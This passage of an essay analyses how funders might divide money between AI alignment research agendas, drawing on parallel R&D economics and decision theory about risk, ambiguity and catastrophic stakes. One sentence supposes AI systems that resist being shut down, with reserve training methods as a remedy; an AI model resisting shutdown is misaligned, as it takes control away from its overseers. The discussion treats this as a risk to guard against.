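A funder can use small grants to decide where to put larger ones. Suppose that a $10 million pilot reveals whether an agenda is viable but does not otherwise advance it. A funder with $200 million could run a pilot for each of two independent agendas and give the remaining $180 million to one that proved viable. If each agenda has a 30% chance of being viable, at least one is viable 51% of the time. The plan succeeds 42.6% of the time, compared with 34.3% for an even split without pilots.

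If the funder learned nothing from the pilots, it would have wasted $20 million, and splitting the rest evenly would succeed 32.4% of the time. The pilots are therefore worth running if they have more than about a one-in-five chance of being informative, provided the funder can tell whether they were.

Economists have studied this choice since the Cold War. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Nelson (1959) considered when the US Air Force should develop several designs at once. He found the case for doing so clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the final system.

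Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recounts an example that Nelson published in 1961. A prototype fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which would take another $50 million and 20 months to complete. A poor design would take another $100 million and 50 months.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Build one prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
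| Build two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Build up to three, one at a time | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than relying on one. Scherer added the last row because Nelson had not considered trying designs one after another. That approach is cheaper still, since a good first prototype makes the others unnecessary, but it takes the longest.

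Scherer also calculated the most profitable plan for projects that cost $1,000 each, have a 1% chance of success, and would yield $25,000 a year after a success. If all the projects must run in the first year, the best plan is to fund 108 of them, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. If the funder can spread them over two years and stop after a success, the best plan is to fund up to 174, which gives an 83% chance. The expected wait rises from 1 year to 1.42 years. Adding a third or fourth year increases profits only slightly.

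How much alignment funders lose by waiting for early results depends on how soon dangerous AI systems might arrive. Resolution, the organisation that Timaeus merged into, believes that superintelligence could arrive within the next few years. Funders who agree have little time to try one agenda after another, so they have more reason to fund several at once. If they expect it to take decades, they can save money by waiting.

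The American atomic bomb programme shows how unreliable early rankings can be. According to Scherer, officials at first supported five ways of producing material for a bomb, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and took four into production. The perceived ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, centrifuges were among the favourites. Eleven months later, officials cancelled the centrifuge plant because the method had proved too difficult, but centrifuges later became the preferred choice of poorer countries.

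A failed attempt can mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard. Wu shows that researchers who know how hard the problem is should work on each approach up to a fixed limit and then abandon it for good. If they do not know, the failure of a second approach suggests that the problem is hard, which makes the first failure weaker evidence against the first approach and makes a third approach look less promising. In one of Wu's examples, a researcher spends 1.06 units of time on each of two approaches in turn, then works on both for 0.13 units before looking for a third.

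A funder may therefore want to preserve some expertise in a stalled research agenda. Dung and Mai similarly suggest keeping alignment methods in reserve. For example, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a training method that made such resistance less likely.

All these gains depend on getting useful evidence in time. A small grant can show whether a team is competent and whether its method works on today's AI systems, but it may not show whether the method would work on much more capable systems, which often determines whether the agenda is viable.

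Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving illustrates the difference. It provides $108 million up front and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. These conditions keep Coefficient Giving from committing more money than Resolution can use, but they do not depend on whether the research is succeeding. Resolution says it will also look for evidence of why alignment is hard, which could help funders decide what to support next.

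### Gaps left by other funders

A risk-neutral funder should care about how the whole field's money is divided, and about its own division only as part of that. Suppose another funder has given A $100 million, and A and B each have an independent 30% chance of being viable. The field then has a 19% chance of success. A new funder with $100 million would raise this to 25.9% by giving everything to A, or to 34.3% by giving everything to B. It should therefore fund only B, which would divide the field's money evenly even though neither funder had diversified.

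Funders who do not talk to each other can easily miss such gaps. Effective Altruism Concepts gives the example of two donors with $10,000 each and two charities that can each use only $10,000. If each donor picks a charity at random and gives it everything, there is a 50% chance that both pick the same one and the other gets nothing.

In the two-agenda model, two funders with $100 million each would succeed 30.1% of the time on average if each chose an agenda at random. They would succeed 34.3% of the time if they agreed to fund different agendas, or if each split its money evenly between the two without any agreement. Splitting can therefore make up for a lack of coordination, but funders who knew each other's plans would not need to split.

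Research groups can also crowd into the same area. *Samaritan Bundles* models charities that compete for donations and choose between types of project with larger and smaller pools of potential donors. Under some conditions, the charities cluster inefficiently on the same type. Alignment researchers may cluster too if most grants go to one agenda, because joining it becomes the easiest way to earn a living. A funder who offers money for other agendas could persuade some of them to work elsewhere.

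Pooling money makes funding gaps easier to see. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its backers include government bodies in several countries, AI companies and philanthropic funds. They can support different agendas through one process instead of each guessing what the others will do.

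However, other funders may have ignored an agenda for good reason. If their lack of interest shows that B's chance of being viable is 10% instead of 30%, giving the new $100 million to B yields a 24.1% chance of success, compared with 25.9% for giving it to A. A funder should find out why others ignored an agenda before treating it as neglected.

### Independent judgement

A funder that chooses every agenda itself is likely to choose ones that share its assumptions. For example, it may believe that future AI systems will resemble today's, and favour agendas that would fail if they did not. Scherer warns of this in industrial research, where one organisation may run many projects at once but favour the same broad technical approaches. Letting people with different views choose some grants can make it less likely that one mistaken assumption makes every grant fail.

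In the correlated-failure table, two agendas that depended on the same 50% assumption had a 30.7% chance of producing a solution. If a second funder with different views could replace one of them with an equally promising agenda that did not depend on that assumption, the chance would rise to 34.3%. But if the replacement were much less promising, the chance would fall.

Making many grants doesn't guarantee this independence. The Alignment Project's first 60 projects come from fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science, so they are less likely to share a technical mistake than 60 projects from one field. But the same process selected all of them, and researchers in different fields can hold the same assumptions about how AI will develop.

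AI companies also have reasons to want research done elsewhere. Business Today (2026) reported that OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project on 19 February. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that research needed to "scale diversity" and that no single organisation could ensure that advanced AI was safe. It wanted to support approaches that researchers could pursue outside the leading AI companies. Outside researchers may notice problems that a company's own staff overlook or have reason to play down.

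Independent criticism is especially valuable when a failed agenda can do harm. Worley (2018) argues in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* that attempts to align artificial general intelligence will probably end in either total success or catastrophe. Other things being equal, pursuing a programme that unexpectedly fails is therefore worse than ignoring one that would have worked. The two-agenda model leaves out this danger because it treats every failure as harmless.

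Suppose that each dead-end agenda a funder supports has a 10% chance of producing a convincing but false solution, and that relying on a false solution would do 1,000 units of harm. Giving all the money to one agenda would do 259 − 70 = 189 units of expected good. Splitting it between two independent agendas would do 343 − 140 = 203 units, because there are now two possible sources of a false solution. The advantage of splitting would fall from 84 units to 14, and would disappear if the chance were about 12%.

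If researchers on each agenda exposed half of the other's false solutions, the expected harm from splitting would fall to 70 units, and the expected good would rise to 273. But this depends on researchers being willing and able to criticise one another. They may hesitate if both teams depend on the same funder and expect it to dislike bad news.

### When one large grant does more good

The two-agenda model assumes that even a small grant can produce some progress. In practice, a research team may first have to hire people, learn a new field and buy computing power. Suppose that the team working on each agenda must spend a fixed amount on such things before it can make any progress. The table shows the chance of success for a funder with $200 million and two independent agendas, each with a 30% chance of being viable.

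| Set-up cost per agenda | All to one agenda | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 34.3% |
| $20 million | 25.0% | 30.3% |
| $50 million | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| $80 million | 21.0% | 10.6% |

Concentrating funding is better once the set-up cost exceeds about $46 million. At $80 million, an even split leaves each agenda with $20 million for research and halves the overall chance of success. If an agenda needed at least $150 million to achieve anything, an even split would have no chance of success.

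Wu finds a similar effect when researchers know how hard a problem is. The more resources it takes to start a new approach, the longer they should persist with their current one. Similarly, Reducing Suffering says that a new charity's first donations can decide whether it ever becomes self-sustaining. Giving several new charities too little to get started would waste the money.

How much set-up costs matter depends on the budget. With $1 billion and a set-up cost of $80 million per agenda, an even split would succeed about 50% of the time, while giving everything to one agenda would succeed 30% of the time. A large funder can afford to start several agendas, so it needs evidence that set-up costs are very high before using them to justify funding only one.

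Researchers may also achieve more by working together. Resolution plans to gather a "critical mass" of researchers who communicate closely and have plenty of computing power. It thinks such a team can work faster than academic groups or small non-profits, and that this speed is necessary because AI companies are moving quickly.

Teamwork alone can't justify putting all the money into one agenda in the original model. Even an infinitely productive team would succeed only if its agenda were viable, so its chance of success could not exceed 30%. An even split between two independent agendas succeeds 34.3% of the time. Funding a single agenda would do better only if teamwork let researchers make progress on more than one agenda, or if small separate teams were much less productive than the model assumes.

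Reducing Suffering offers a similar comparison for two altruists deciding whether to join the same start-up. Each start-up has a 3% chance of succeeding, and a second success would add little. If the altruists join separate start-ups that succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is 5.9%. Joining the same one is better only if their cooperation would raise its chance of success above 5.9%.

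However, a funder can support a single organisation without backing a single agenda. Resolution intends to pursue several research areas that interact, and will use a small part of its grant to fund research elsewhere. If the areas are complements, pursuing them in one place could help each progress. But the same leaders choose all the areas, so they may make the same mistakes in each, and they may be slow to abandon their favourite ideas. In Wu's model of an investor and an entrepreneur who share the proceeds of a success, the entrepreneur spends too long on each approach and tries too few.

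Every extra grant also takes time to assess and manage. *Give to multiple charities?* (2013) gives an extreme example from a charity worker who knew of a man sending $3 cheques to 75 charities. Each cheque cost more than $3 to process, so his $225 left the charities worse off. A foundation's fixed costs are far larger. A $50,000 assessment would add 0.5% to the cost of a $10 million grant but 50% to that of a $100,000 grant.

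The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its first round and funded 60 projects. UK AISI assessed all the applications and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them further. Resolution says that its grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. A single large grant takes less work per dollar, but an open competition can find researchers whom the funder has never met.

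The time saved could also help a funder choose better. In the original model, giving everything to one agenda would match the even split if further study let the funder find an agenda with about a 40% chance of being viable instead of 30%. Reviewers have a weak record at ranking strong proposals, so a few extra weeks of reading may not be enough. A funder who knows the field well might manage it, particularly if an expert could check an agenda's main weakness before any large grant.

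## May an altruist be averse to risk or ambiguity?

A risk-neutral funder has several reasons to spread alignment grants, but each applies only where spreading does more expected good. Buchak, however, argues that a donor who cares only about doing good can rationally give up some expected good for a narrower range of outcomes. Such a donor might split a budget between two charities even if every extra dollar does as much good as the last, the condition under which Landsburg's case for choosing one charity is strongest.

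### Risk-weighted expected utility

A donor can calculate an expected value by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. This gives the same answer as averaging the outcomes directly. Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), uses this method but lets the donor give an improvement less weight than its probability.

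If the outcomes run from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, and pᵢ is the chance of getting at least uᵢ, then

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function, r, turns probabilities into weights. It gives an impossible improvement a weight of 0 and a certain one a weight of 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, REU is the same as expected value. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 0.25, so the donor is risk-averse. With this function, a gamble's REU equals the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse outcome.

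Buchak imagines a donor with $200 and two charities. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity that gets it is effective, and 1 unit if it is not. Suppose each charity has a 50% chance of being effective, and r(p) = p²:

- All to one charity: 2 + (0.5² × 2) = 2.5
- Even split, charities independent: 2 + (0.75² × 1) + (0.25² × 1) = 2.625
- Even split, exactly one charity effective: 3

The expected good is 3 units in every case, so a risk-neutral donor would be indifferent. The risk-averse donor prefers to split, most strongly when one charity is sure to succeed if the other fails. If the two charities always succeeded or failed together, splitting would score 2.5, no better than giving everything to one charity.

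The donor can still prefer to split when one charity is worse. If the second charity has only a 40% chance of being effective, independently of the first, an even split does 2.9 units of expected good instead of 3. But its score is 2 + 0.7² + 0.2² = 2.53, still above 2.5. The donor would keep splitting until the second charity's chance fell to about 37%.

### What the standard theory requires

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) distinguishes two versions of the standard theory of rational choice, only one of which requires an altruist to be risk-neutral about lives.

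The first version takes the value of each outcome as given. If every life counts the same, the donor should maximise the expected number of lives saved. The traditional defence of this policy is that it almost certainly does best over an infinitely long series of independent choices. Most decision theorists find this unconvincing, because nobody makes infinitely many choices.

The second version starts with rules for consistent preferences. Anyone who follows the rules acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility function, but that function can rise more and more slowly as the number of lives grows. A donor can therefore be as risk-averse about lives as they like. Tarsney regards this as a gap in the theory, since it does not even require a donor to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten.

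Buchak departs from both versions by giving up the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two options should not depend on what happens in cases where both lead to the same result. Suppose a donor can either save 100 people for certain or take a gamble with an 89% chance of saving 100, a 10% chance of saving 200 and a 1% chance of saving nobody. With r(p) = p², the sure option scores 100 and the gamble 99.01, so the donor chooses the sure option.

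Now suppose that in the 89% of cases where both options would have saved 100 people, both save nobody. The donor must choose between an 11% chance of saving 100 people and a 10% chance of saving 200. The scores are 1.21 and 2, so the donor switches to the gamble. The switch violates the sure-thing principle, because only the cases in which the choice makes no difference have changed. It is consistent with Buchak's theory, in which the weight of an improvement depends on the donor's whole range of outcomes. Taking the gamble meant giving up a guarantee only in the first choice.

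### Unknown probabilities

A funder of new research may not know whether a project's chance of success is 25% or 75%. This uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called ambiguity. A typical ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour wins.

Buchak represents this attitude with a rule called α-maximin. The donor works out a gift's expected value under each set of probabilities they consider possible, and then combines the lowest and highest results:

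value = (1 − α) × lowest expected value + α × highest expected value

An α below 0.5 makes the donor ambiguity-averse. Suppose α is 0.25 and each charity's chance of being effective is either 25% or 75%. Giving all $200 to one charity does 2.5 units of expected good in the bad case and 3.5 in the good case, so its value is 2.75.

If both charities could have a 25% chance at once, the expected good from an even split also ranges from 2.5 to 3.5 units and is worth 2.75 to the donor, so spreading the money does not help. But if the donor knows that when one charity's chance is 25%, the other's must be 75%, the split does 3 units of expected good whichever charity has the lower chance. It is therefore worth 3, and the donor prefers it.

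Splitting donations helps an ambiguity-averse donor only when the unknown probabilities constrain each other. They might do so for two research programmes based on opposing scientific models, because evidence against one model would favour the other. This condition is stricter than the one for risk. An ambiguity-averse donor has no reason to split between two charities whose odds are unknown for unrelated reasons, whereas a risk-averse donor does have a reason if the charities succeed independently.

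### Buchak's three exceptions

The calculations so far hold the rest of the world fixed. Buchak identifies three situations in which a risk-averse donor who considers the rest of the world might prefer not to split.

A gift can act as insurance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a disease is present, which would make the world 3 units worse. The first charity's vitamins work well only if the disease is present, while the second charity's vitamins have an independent 50% chance of working well. If the options are scored by the state of the world, giving everything to the first charity scores 1.25, splitting the money scores 0.875, and giving everything to the second scores 0.5. The donor should give all the money to the charity that does the most good in the worst case.

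If other donors have already given $200 to the first charity and nothing to the second, our donor can best balance the total by giving all $200 to the second. In the original example with independent 50% chances, this scores 5.25, compared with 5.125 for splitting and 5 for giving more to the first charity. A risk-averse donor therefore needs to know what others are funding, as does a risk-neutral donor looking for neglected agendas.

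Tarsney describes the remaining exception. Even a risk-averse donor should give everything to the charity with the higher expected value if the donor is uncertain enough about how good the world already is.

Buchak thinks these exceptions leave plenty of room for diversification. A donor who cares about one place or problem may face much less background uncertainty than one who cares about the whole world. She also thinks the case for splitting donations remains strong when people consider all their giving together, because the total may be large enough to outweigh the uncertainty in the rest of the world.

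### Caution on other people's behalf

Snowden argues that people may be cautious about their own lives, but that when a choice affects the welfare of others, as a donor's does, they should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare. In an earlier paper on whether risk aversion justifies giving to several charities, Snowden (2015) concluded that an altruistic donor making a single decision should give to only one.

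A donor's caution can fail to serve the people it is meant to help. In one example, ten people are in danger. A safe plan would rescue four of them, chosen by lot, while a risky plan has a 50% chance of rescuing all ten and otherwise rescues nobody. A donor who adds up the lives saved and then weights the probabilities by r(p) = p² scores the safe plan at 4 and the risky one at 2.5. Yet each person has a 40% chance of rescue under the safe plan and a 50% chance under the risky one, so all ten would choose the risky plan, however risk-averse they were.

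A donor who wants to respect other people's attitudes to risk must decide whether to combine everyone's welfare first or work out each person's prospects first, and the two methods can give opposite answers. Buchak accepts that her theory faces this choice and credits Snowden with pointing it out.

Beneficiaries' own attitudes to risk need not support risk neutrality when everyone gets the same outcome. Suppose one medical research plan will certainly give every patient three extra years of life, and another has an even chance of giving every patient two years or four. Risk-averse patients would all prefer the first plan. A donor who insisted on risk neutrality would be overruling the patients' attitudes, and would need a further argument to justify doing so. Research often produces shared gains, because a discovery that works for one person usually works for many.

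It is also unclear whose attitude to risk a donor should adopt. Buchak lists the donor's own, that of the people the gift would help, and a single correct attitude for everyone. Because many people are risk-averse, she thinks either of the first two would often lead to caution. Some philosophers propose deferring to people's attitudes where we know them and being cautious where we do not. Mogensen, in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects to using this proposal to justify caution on behalf of future generations.

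### An uncertain background

Tarsney's argument uses a principle that almost every decision theorist accepts, which is that one should not choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of good, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, if one ticket pays $1 when a coin lands heads and another pays $2 when it lands tails, the second dominates the first because it offers the same chance of a larger prize, even though it pays less if the coin lands heads. There seems to be no reason to choose a dominated option, and a donor who follows REU never prefers one.

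A gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death could turn out better or worse than doing nothing. Neither option dominates, so a cautious person could refuse the gamble.

This changes if the person cares about the total good in the world and does not know what that total would otherwise be. For any level of total good, the gamble lifts the world to that level if it succeeds and the world would otherwise have fallen short by no more than two lives. It drops the world below that level if it fails and the world would otherwise have been above it by less than one life. If all nearby totals are about equally likely, the first case is twice as likely as the second, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching that level. If the same is true at every level, the gamble dominates doing nothing, and even a very risk-averse person should take it.

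This is possible when the background uncertainty is wide compared with what is at stake, and when very good or very bad totals do not become improbable too quickly. A bell curve fails the second condition, but a distribution whose tails shrink exponentially or more slowly meets it.

The uncertainty need not be enormous. Tarsney considers someone whose probability distribution for the background total has exponential tails, and who is 95% sure that the total lies within 500 lives of their best guess. If a gamble has a 50% chance of losing one life and some chance of saving two, its expected value is positive when the chance of saving two exceeds 25%. It dominates doing nothing when that chance exceeds about 25.2%, which leaves hardly any room for risk aversion.

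The same reasoning applies to Buchak's $200 donor when the charities have a 50% and a 40% chance of being effective. She would split her money between them if the rest of the world were fixed. With exponential tails, giving everything to the better charity dominates splitting once her 95% range for the welfare of the rest of the world extends more than about 7.4 units either side of her best guess. Karnofsky's long shot, a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, dominates a sure grant that prevents 400 once the range extends about 30,000 lives either way. Anyone who cares about the welfare of the whole world is surely more uncertain about it than that.

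A risk-averse donor can still have reason to split her giving under background uncertainty. If Buchak's two charities each have a 50% chance of success and are independent, neither splitting nor giving everything to one charity dominates, and she still prefers to split. But she can no longer justify giving up much expected good to do so. When the background uncertainty is wide enough, her risk aversion matters little except when the options have about the same expected good.

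The result also weakens for very small probabilities. If Tarsney's gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, its expected value would be positive at a chance of 0.025%, but it would dominate doing nothing only at about 0.3%, some twelve times higher. For a choice between a sure benefit and a long shot, the chance below which the long shot cannot dominate is roughly

sure benefit ÷ width of the middle half of the background distribution

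If the sure benefit is ten lives and the middle half of the background distribution spans a billion lives, the threshold probability is about one in 100 million. If the long shot's chance of success is lower than that, no prize is large enough to make it stochastically dominant. Tarsney thinks stochastic dominance should be the only test of rational choice, so he would allow a donor to take such a long shot or refuse it.

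A grant's success must also be independent of the background. Vitamins that work only when a disease is present fail this condition, because they do the most good when the world is worse. This dependence matters especially for work against catastrophes.

### The long run

A risk-averse donor can also reach nearly risk-neutral conclusions by considering many grants together. With r(p) = p², one of Karnofsky's long shots on its own scores only 50 deaths prevented, a tenth of its expected value. But good and bad luck partly cancel out across independent grants, so the score per grant rises as the donor plans more of them.

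| Independent long shots in the plan | Risk-weighted score per grant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 249 |
| 100 | 416 |
| 1,000 | 473 |
| 10,000 | 492 |

Suppose the alternative to each long shot is a sure grant that prevents 60 deaths. A donor who considers each decision separately will always choose the sure grant, and after 100 grants will have prevented 6,000 deaths. The 100 long shots would have been worth almost seven times as much by the donor's own standard.

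Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, uses this kind of conflict to challenge Buchak's theory. Under common assumptions about how people should plan, a rational person chooses between whole courses of action, not between single gambles, and the theory then recommends approximately what expected utility theory does. Its defenders could relax those assumptions and let people judge each gamble separately. But a person's choices would then depend on how they grouped their decisions, which would weaken the case that the theory describes a steady attitude to risk.

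Thoma's argument avoids the usual objection to long-run arguments because it does not need an infinite series of choices, but it remains controversial. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson (2021) concludes that such arguments do not defeat theories that allow risk aversion.

The calculation also depends on the grants succeeding or failing independently. Suppose all the long shots rest on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed. Each grant still has a 10% chance overall, but a plan with 100 of them scores only about 222 per grant, and adding more can never raise that score above 250. A risk-averse funder whose projects share an assumption therefore cannot make its results predictable just by funding more of them.

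Luck can average out across many donors as well as across one donor's many grants. If 1,000 people each fund one independent long shot, the total good they do is as predictable as if a single foundation had funded all 1,000. A small donor who cares about that total can therefore be almost risk-neutral about their own grant, even if they never make another. A donor who still insists on a safe grant probably cares about something besides the total.

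### Wanting to make a difference

A donor who cares about the difference they make may want to be sure that their own gift does some good. Buchak notes that for such donors the status quo is fixed by definition, because doing nothing makes no difference. Uncertainty about the rest of the world then no longer affects the calculation, and her original argument for splitting donations applies again.

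Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call this attitude difference-making risk aversion and suspect it is common among donors. In their example, Mustafa is choosing between a charity that distributes bed nets and one that treats parasitic worms. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting his $1,000 between them might reduce the chance that he achieves nothing to 25%, and he finds this attractive even though he thinks the bed nets are slightly better in expectation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greaves said that difference-making risk aversion is not what people normally mean by risk aversion.

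Wanting to make a difference is different from wanting the world to be better. Greaves and colleagues describe Jon, who has gone to help after a landslide. In a severe disaster, he would save six people and 14 others would die. In a mild one, he would save two and one would die. If he cares about the size of his contribution, he should hope for the severe disaster. Jon has no control over the landslide, so this hope cannot affect what he does, but difference-making risk aversion can lead people to make worse choices.

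Suppose a fair coin decides how good the world will be, and a donor can choose between two grants:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World with no grant | 10 | 0 |
| World with grant A | 20 | 10 |
| World with grant B | 10 | 30 |
| Difference made by A | 10 | 10 |
| Difference made by B | 0 | 30 |

Grant A gives an even chance of a world worth 10 or 20, and grant B an even chance of one worth 10 or 30, so B stochastically dominates A. But A is sure to make a difference of 10, while B may make none. A donor who applies r(p) = p² to the difference made scores A at 10 and B at 7.5, and so chooses the grant that gives the world worse prospects. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such a preference cannot be purely benevolent.

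The problem is easier to see when several donors act this way. In another of their examples, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe or a risky project. The safe project saves two lives but also does some harm, say the equivalent of half a life. The risky project has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and if both donors choose it, exactly one will succeed.

With r(p) = p², each donor scores the safe project at 1.5 and the risky one at 1, so both choose the safe one. Together they do as much good as saving three lives, but if both had taken the risk, they would have saved four for certain. Talking would not help, because each would still want the surer result for himself. If they cared about the total, they could agree to both take the risk.

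Larger groups do not need such a neat arrangement. Suppose 1,000 donors each choose a grant that is certain to prevent 400 deaths instead of one of Karnofsky's long shots. Together they prevent 400,000 deaths. If they had all chosen independent long shots, they would have expected to prevent 500,000, with less than a 2% chance of preventing fewer than 400,000. Each donor has made the result of their own gift certain, though the total would have been fairly predictable anyway.

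Ambiguity aversion can have the same effect. Suppose two donors must each bet on either the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or the urn with the unknown mixture. One donor wins if the ball drawn from her urn is red, the other if it is black. A winning bet saves ten lives if it is on the known urn and 11 if it is on the unknown one. Each donor thinks her chance of winning with the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%. If α is 0.25, each donor values a bet on the known urn at 5 lives and a bet on the unknown urn at 4.95, so both choose the known urn and together save ten. If both had chosen the unknown urn, one of them would still have won, and they would have saved 11.

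Greaves and colleagues argue that wanting to make a difference can conflict with wanting the world to be better, and that many donors who act on the first wish believe they are simply doing good. They do not say that this wish is always wrong, since people may reasonably want their lives to be meaningful. Nor do they attribute every failure of this kind to it. Donors who care only about the state of the world can also obstruct one another if some are more risk-averse than others.

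A defender could measure the difference in another way. *Better difference-making views* suggests sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which outcome goes with heads. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, grant A gives 10 and 20, and grant B gives 10 and 30. After sorting, A's differences are 10 and 10 and B's are 10 and 20, so the donor correctly prefers B. The article also suggests that doing nothing need not be the only baseline. Most of its proposals have the drawback that a donor's preference between two grants can depend on which other grants are available.

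### What each side has established

Buchak has shown that a donor can have a consistent reason to split money between charities even when splitting does slightly less expected good. She has not shown that altruists ought to have this attitude, or settled whose attitude to risk they should use. Snowden's case against caution is strongest when beneficiaries face separate risks, and weaker when they all gain or lose together.

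Tarsney has shown that a risk-averse donor who cares about the whole world should often choose as a risk-neutral one would. This holds if the donor is very uncertain about how well the world will go apart from the grant, with thick enough tails in that uncertainty, and if the grant's success is independent of this background and not extremely unlikely. Thoma reaches a similar conclusion for long series of choices, though philosophers still dispute her assumptions. A donor can avoid both arguments by caring about the difference they make themselves, but Greaves and colleagues have shown that such a donor can end up choosing a grant that is worse for the world.

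For ordinary research grants, risk aversion is therefore a good reason to split money between projects that look about equally promising, but a poor reason to give up much expected good. A funder who cares about the total good done can usually rely on other people's successes to make up for its own failures, unless one event would make everyone's projects fail together.

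## Do catastrophic stakes call for risk aversion?

If all that matters is whether an AI catastrophe happens, risk-averse and risk-neutral funders should rank grants to prevent one in exactly the same way. Risk aversion then gives funders no reason to prefer grants that are sure to help, even though a catastrophe could ruin every altruist's projects at once and no funder could count on other people's successes to make up for it.

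### When there are only two outcomes

Suppose the future can turn out in just two ways, catastrophe (C) or safety (S), and that a grant leaves the world with a probability p of safety. Its value is then

- Expected utility: u(C) + p × (u(S) − u(C))
- Risk-weighted expected utility: u(C) + r(p) × (u(S) − u(C))

Here u measures how good each outcome is, and r is the risk function from Buchak's theory. A funder's risk aversion may affect the shape of either function, but it does not change how the grants rank. The formulas use only two values of u, and r(p) rises whenever p does, so both favour the grant with the highest probability of safety. The ranking would stay the same even if the catastrophe were a thousand times worse.

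Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%. One grant is certain to cut it by 0.1 percentage points. Another has a 1% chance of cutting it by 10 points and otherwise does nothing.

- Sure cut: 80% + 0.1% = 80.1% chance of safety
- Long shot: (0.99 × 80%) + (0.01 × 90%) = 80.1% chance of safety

The grants are equally good for every funder, however risk-averse. A patient with a 20% chance of dying in an operation is in a similar position. One drug lowers that chance to 19.9% for every patient, and another lowers it to 10% for one patient in a hundred. If nobody can tell who that patient will be, the two drugs are equally good.

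Spreading money can still make safety more likely, as in the earlier example of two agendas that might be dead ends. When it does, every funder should prefer to spread their money, whatever their attitude to risk.

Some funders will still dislike the long shot because it has a 99% chance of leaving the risk unchanged. If they weight probabilities by r(p) = p² when they value the size of the cut, the sure grant scores 0.1 points and the long shot only 0.01² × 10 = 0.001. But a cut in risk is valuable only because it makes a catastrophe less likely, and each point is worth as much as any other. A funder who pays extra for a sure cut therefore gets a lower chance of avoiding catastrophe for the same money.

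Even the sure cut will probably not change the outcome. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the catastrophe would have been avoided without it or happens despite it. The long shot is just as unlikely to change the outcome, so a donor who wants to be the one who prevents the catastrophe has no reason to prefer either. The sure cut's only advantage is a more reliable sense of progress. Visible results help a funder learn which grantees to trust, but a risk-neutral funder would value them for that reason too.

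### Where the result stops

The tie depends on there being only two outcomes. Suppose the future has a 20% chance of being catastrophic (worth 0), a 40% chance of being mediocre (worth 50) and a 40% chance of being excellent (worth 100). One grant moves one percentage point of probability from catastrophic to mediocre, adding 0.5 units of expected value. Another moves 1.1 points from mediocre to excellent, adding 0.55. A risk-neutral funder prefers the second grant. For a risk-averse funder with r(p) = p², the grants add about 0.81 and 0.45 units, so this funder prefers the first, which reduces the chance of catastrophe.

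Ambiguity can also break the tie. Suppose the long shot's chance of a 10-point cut could be anything from 0% to 2%. The chance of safety would then be between 80% and 80.2%. An ambiguity-averse funder who gives three-quarters of the weight to the lowest figure and the rest to the highest values the long shot at 80.05%, so prefers the sure cut.

Ambiguity aversion can also favour work that helps only if the danger is great, so it might favour research that will matter only if alignment proves very hard. If the risk might be as low as 10% or as high as 50%, this funder values a one-percentage-point cut at 0.75 points if it happens only in the 50% case, and at 0.25 points if it happens only in the 10% case.

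A funder may also have to choose between preventing a catastrophe and doing surer good elsewhere. Buchak compares a health programme with one that makes an already small chance of nuclear annihilation even smaller. Suppose safety is worth a million units more than catastrophe, and a grant cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth 100 units in expectation. A health charity could do 120 units of good with the same money, whether or not the catastrophe happens. A risk-neutral funder would choose the charity. With r(p) = p², the charity still scores 120, but the score for prevention depends on how likely the catastrophe already is:

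- Risk of 20%: (0.8001² − 0.8²) × 1,000,000 ≈ 160
- Risk of 60%: (0.4001² − 0.4²) × 1,000,000 ≈ 80

Preventing an unlikely catastrophe is like buying insurance, which appeals to the risk-averse. If catastrophe is likely, though, safety is the lucky outcome, and trying to bring it about is more like buying a lottery ticket. With this risk function, the switch happens when the probability of catastrophe is 50%.

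Greaves and colleagues observe that many donors who fund poverty relief instead of work on existential risks, the risks of human extinction or a similar disaster, cite risk aversion as their reason. They reply that this reason makes sense only if the donors are averse to risk in the difference they make themselves. In the two-outcome case, this reply is right as long as catastrophe is the less likely outcome. A bigger complication arises if extinction is not the worst possible outcome.

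### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

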